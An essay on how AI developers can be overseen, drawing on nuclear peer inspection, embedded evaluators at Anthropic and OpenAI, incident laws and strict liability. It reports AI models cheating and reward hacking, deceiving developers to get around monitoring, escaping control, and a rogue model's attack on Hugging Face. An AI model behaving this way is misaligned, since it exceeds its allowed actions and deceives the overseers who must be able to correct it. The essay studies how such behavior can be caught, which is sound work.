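In response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that operated American nuclear plants decided to start inspecting one another. By the end of that year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each site about every two years, spend weeks watching people work, and then rate the plant. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the chief executives of the other companies do, and the industry's insurer takes them into account when it sets premiums.

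INPO's record is good on the whole. By industry counts, emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to less than one. The government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had also tightened its rules, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. Its influence is clearest at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the commission closed in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left.

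The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep into the lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel liner to hold back the pressure. Staff had seen acid deposits there for years and had come to treat them as a cleaning problem. Neither INPO nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at the plant had caught the damage. Inspectors from the same industry may overlook the same problems as the staff they inspect.

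Plants accepted this scrutiny because they shared the consequences of one another's failures. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO, called them "hostages of each other". Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Federal law also makes all reactor owners contribute more than $150 million per reactor, at recent rates, if a disaster at one reactor exceeds its insurance. Most of the utilities had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by telling another company about a problem.

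AI developers have some reason to want inspections of one another, since a disaster at one company could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But a developer that revealed how it trains its models to a rival's inspectors might lose its lead, and it would pay nothing toward damage caused by that rival. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, but it shares information and research and does not inspect its members. If the law required developers to pay into a common fund for damage caused by any of their models, they would have more reason to want inspections.

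### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason. Outside testers had usually received a finished model shortly before release, but the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development.

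Anthropic started first, and by 15 October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets.

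Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The company is setting up three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. The lowest level covers narrow reviews that evaluators need permission to publish, such as the nonprofit SecureBio's review of Anthropic's analysis of chemical and biological weapons. When an "independent evaluator" is said to have examined a model, it therefore helps to know which kind it was.

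OpenAI's program began in November with narrower terms. Transluce, for example, has a six-week pilot to review how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. UA.News reports in *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect intellectual property or security, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable.

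Several researchers consider OpenAI's new safety program much less than Sam Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and the choice of evaluators but thought it clearly fell short of Altman's pledge.

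Evaluators can learn how often a model cheats by studying the model, but they need the missing messages to detect normalization of deviance. They would have to compare what staff wrote when they first noticed the cheating with what they wrote a year later to learn whether staff had come to accept it. METR is better placed to find this out at Anthropic, which encourages its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

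Anthropic compares its arrangement to the government examiners who work permanently inside large American banks. Such examiners were inside several of the banks that nearly collapsed in 2008, and a 2009 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its own staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. People who spend years inside another organization can gradually come to share its staff's view of what is normal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits this risk by moving its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. At AI developers, the risk is probably small while the pilots last weeks or months, but it will grow if the arrangements become permanent.

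Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that evaluators can halt a training run or delay a release. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if developers gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

### Whether outsiders know enough

The most serious objection to all these arrangements is that outsiders don't understand the technology well enough. Barkett and colleagues concede much of this. They argue that people gain expertise in the most advanced systems by building them, so the gap between developers and everyone else widens every year. The FAA delegated work to Boeing for much the same reason.

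The small size of outside teams is also a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, leaving much of the company's work unexamined.

Outside investigators can use a company's expertise without giving up control. The NTSB asks manufacturers to lend it engineers, but the board's own staff lead the investigation and its members determine the cause. Companies can still try to influence the investigation, but they must argue in front of other parties who know the subject, such as the pilots' union. An AI investigation could include engineers from rival developers in the same way, if concerns about trade secrets could be resolved.

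Outsiders also need less expertise to detect drift than to build a model. Vaughan was not a rocket engineer, but she could trace the shifting baseline in NASA's files. An auditor could check whether a developer wrote down a limit before testing, who approved an exception and whether the next release used the same limit. Judging whether researchers understand the cause of a model's behavior is much harder, so the objection about expertise is a strong one for that part of the working test. So far, though, the developers' own researchers often can't explain the cause either.

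### Laws in force, and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

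The law requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. This bears on normalization of deviance because a company can no longer loosen its written standard quietly, though the rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It also doesn't cover informal limits, such as how much cheating testers tolerate, where drift is most likely.

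The definition of an incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. An incident law meant to catch drift would also need to cover escapes that cause no harm.

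New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The FRONTIER Act would replace state laws like these with federal rules. That would be a good exchange if Congress kept the federal rules strong, but states would no longer be able to act first.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. EU regulators gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a company or restrict a model's sale. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, companies should submit an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company says it meets both the Californian and European requirements. The European rules apply to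 models that companies put on the market there, so they may not cover an experimental model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Whistleblower laws help least when employees have come to see deviance as normal. California's law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. An employee who accepts a recurring anomaly doesn't believe either of these things. The law can still protect a newcomer who finds the accepted practice alarming, or someone like Boisjoly who changes their mind.

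In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for its own program, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the accord has had some effect. But it includes no way to enforce the pledge, which a company could meet with a narrow review.

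### Competitive pressure and liability

Most of these safeguards can reveal drift without changing what a developer gains from going faster than its rivals.

| Safeguard | Can it reveal drift? | Does it reduce competitive pressure? | State in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident investigation | Yes, usually after an incident | No | Two bills in Congress |
| Confidential reporting | Yes, if people still notice the anomaly | No | One bill, for cybersecurity |
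| Regulator's approval | Yes, if the regulator checks for itself | Yes, for every company it covers | Proposed in the US; EU regulators can restrict models |
| Peer inspection | Yes, mainly to other companies | Only if companies share losses | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, within the limits of their access | Not by themselves | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Reporting and whistleblower laws | Partly | Very little | In force in California and the EU |

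However, evaluators embedded in every company could have an important indirect effect by checking whether developers are keeping an agreement to slow down. A developer is unlikely to slow down under such an agreement unless it can tell whether its rivals are doing the same, which may be why Dario Amodei's September essay made embedded evaluators the first step toward pacing development.

Liability could act on competitive pressure more directly. Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to the rule that a tiger's owner is responsible if the tiger hurts someone. The idea gained support after the summer's incidents because, without it, most victims of a careless developer would have to prove negligence while the developer held most of the evidence.

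The earlier example of two competing developers shows how this might work. Racing gained a developer 10 points of competitive position but raised the chance of a disaster by 4 percentage points. Since a disaster would lose the developer 100 points, the expected loss from racing was 4 points. If the law made each developer pay for the harm to everyone else, raising its loss from a disaster to 300 points, the expected loss from racing would be 12 points, more than the 10 gained. Both would then do better to pause, without having to trust each other.

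This works only if the company can pay. A developer worth 200 points can't lose 300, so its expected cost from racing would be at most 8. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers have little history to base prices on.

Liability also works better against deliberate risk-taking than against drift. Suppose staff are so used to misbehavior that they think the danger is a tenth of what it really is. The expected penalty for racing would seem to them to be only 1.2 points, even with the same 300-point penalty, and they would go ahead. Barkett and colleagues' "amoral calculator" would respond to the penalty, but Vaughan's sincere engineers might not notice that it applied to them.

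Kahn also notes that strict liability might not work, and that it could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, since the companies could be liable for what strangers did with them. It might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, perhaps because a company that must pay for misuse would rather control the use itself.

California's suit against OpenAI is a first test of what courts can do under existing law. The state alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026), *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court might count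 violations very differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Those remedies could affect the company's incentives far more.

Liability can also conflict with openness. The state's evidence in the suit, according to the Associated Press, includes OpenAI's own disclosures about the weaknesses of its monitoring, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Aviation reduces this conflict by separating lawsuits from safety investigations. Families can sue an airline or manufacturer using evidence they gather themselves, but they can't rely on the NTSB's conclusions about the cause. OpenAI had no comparable protection when it published its account of the Hugging Face breach.
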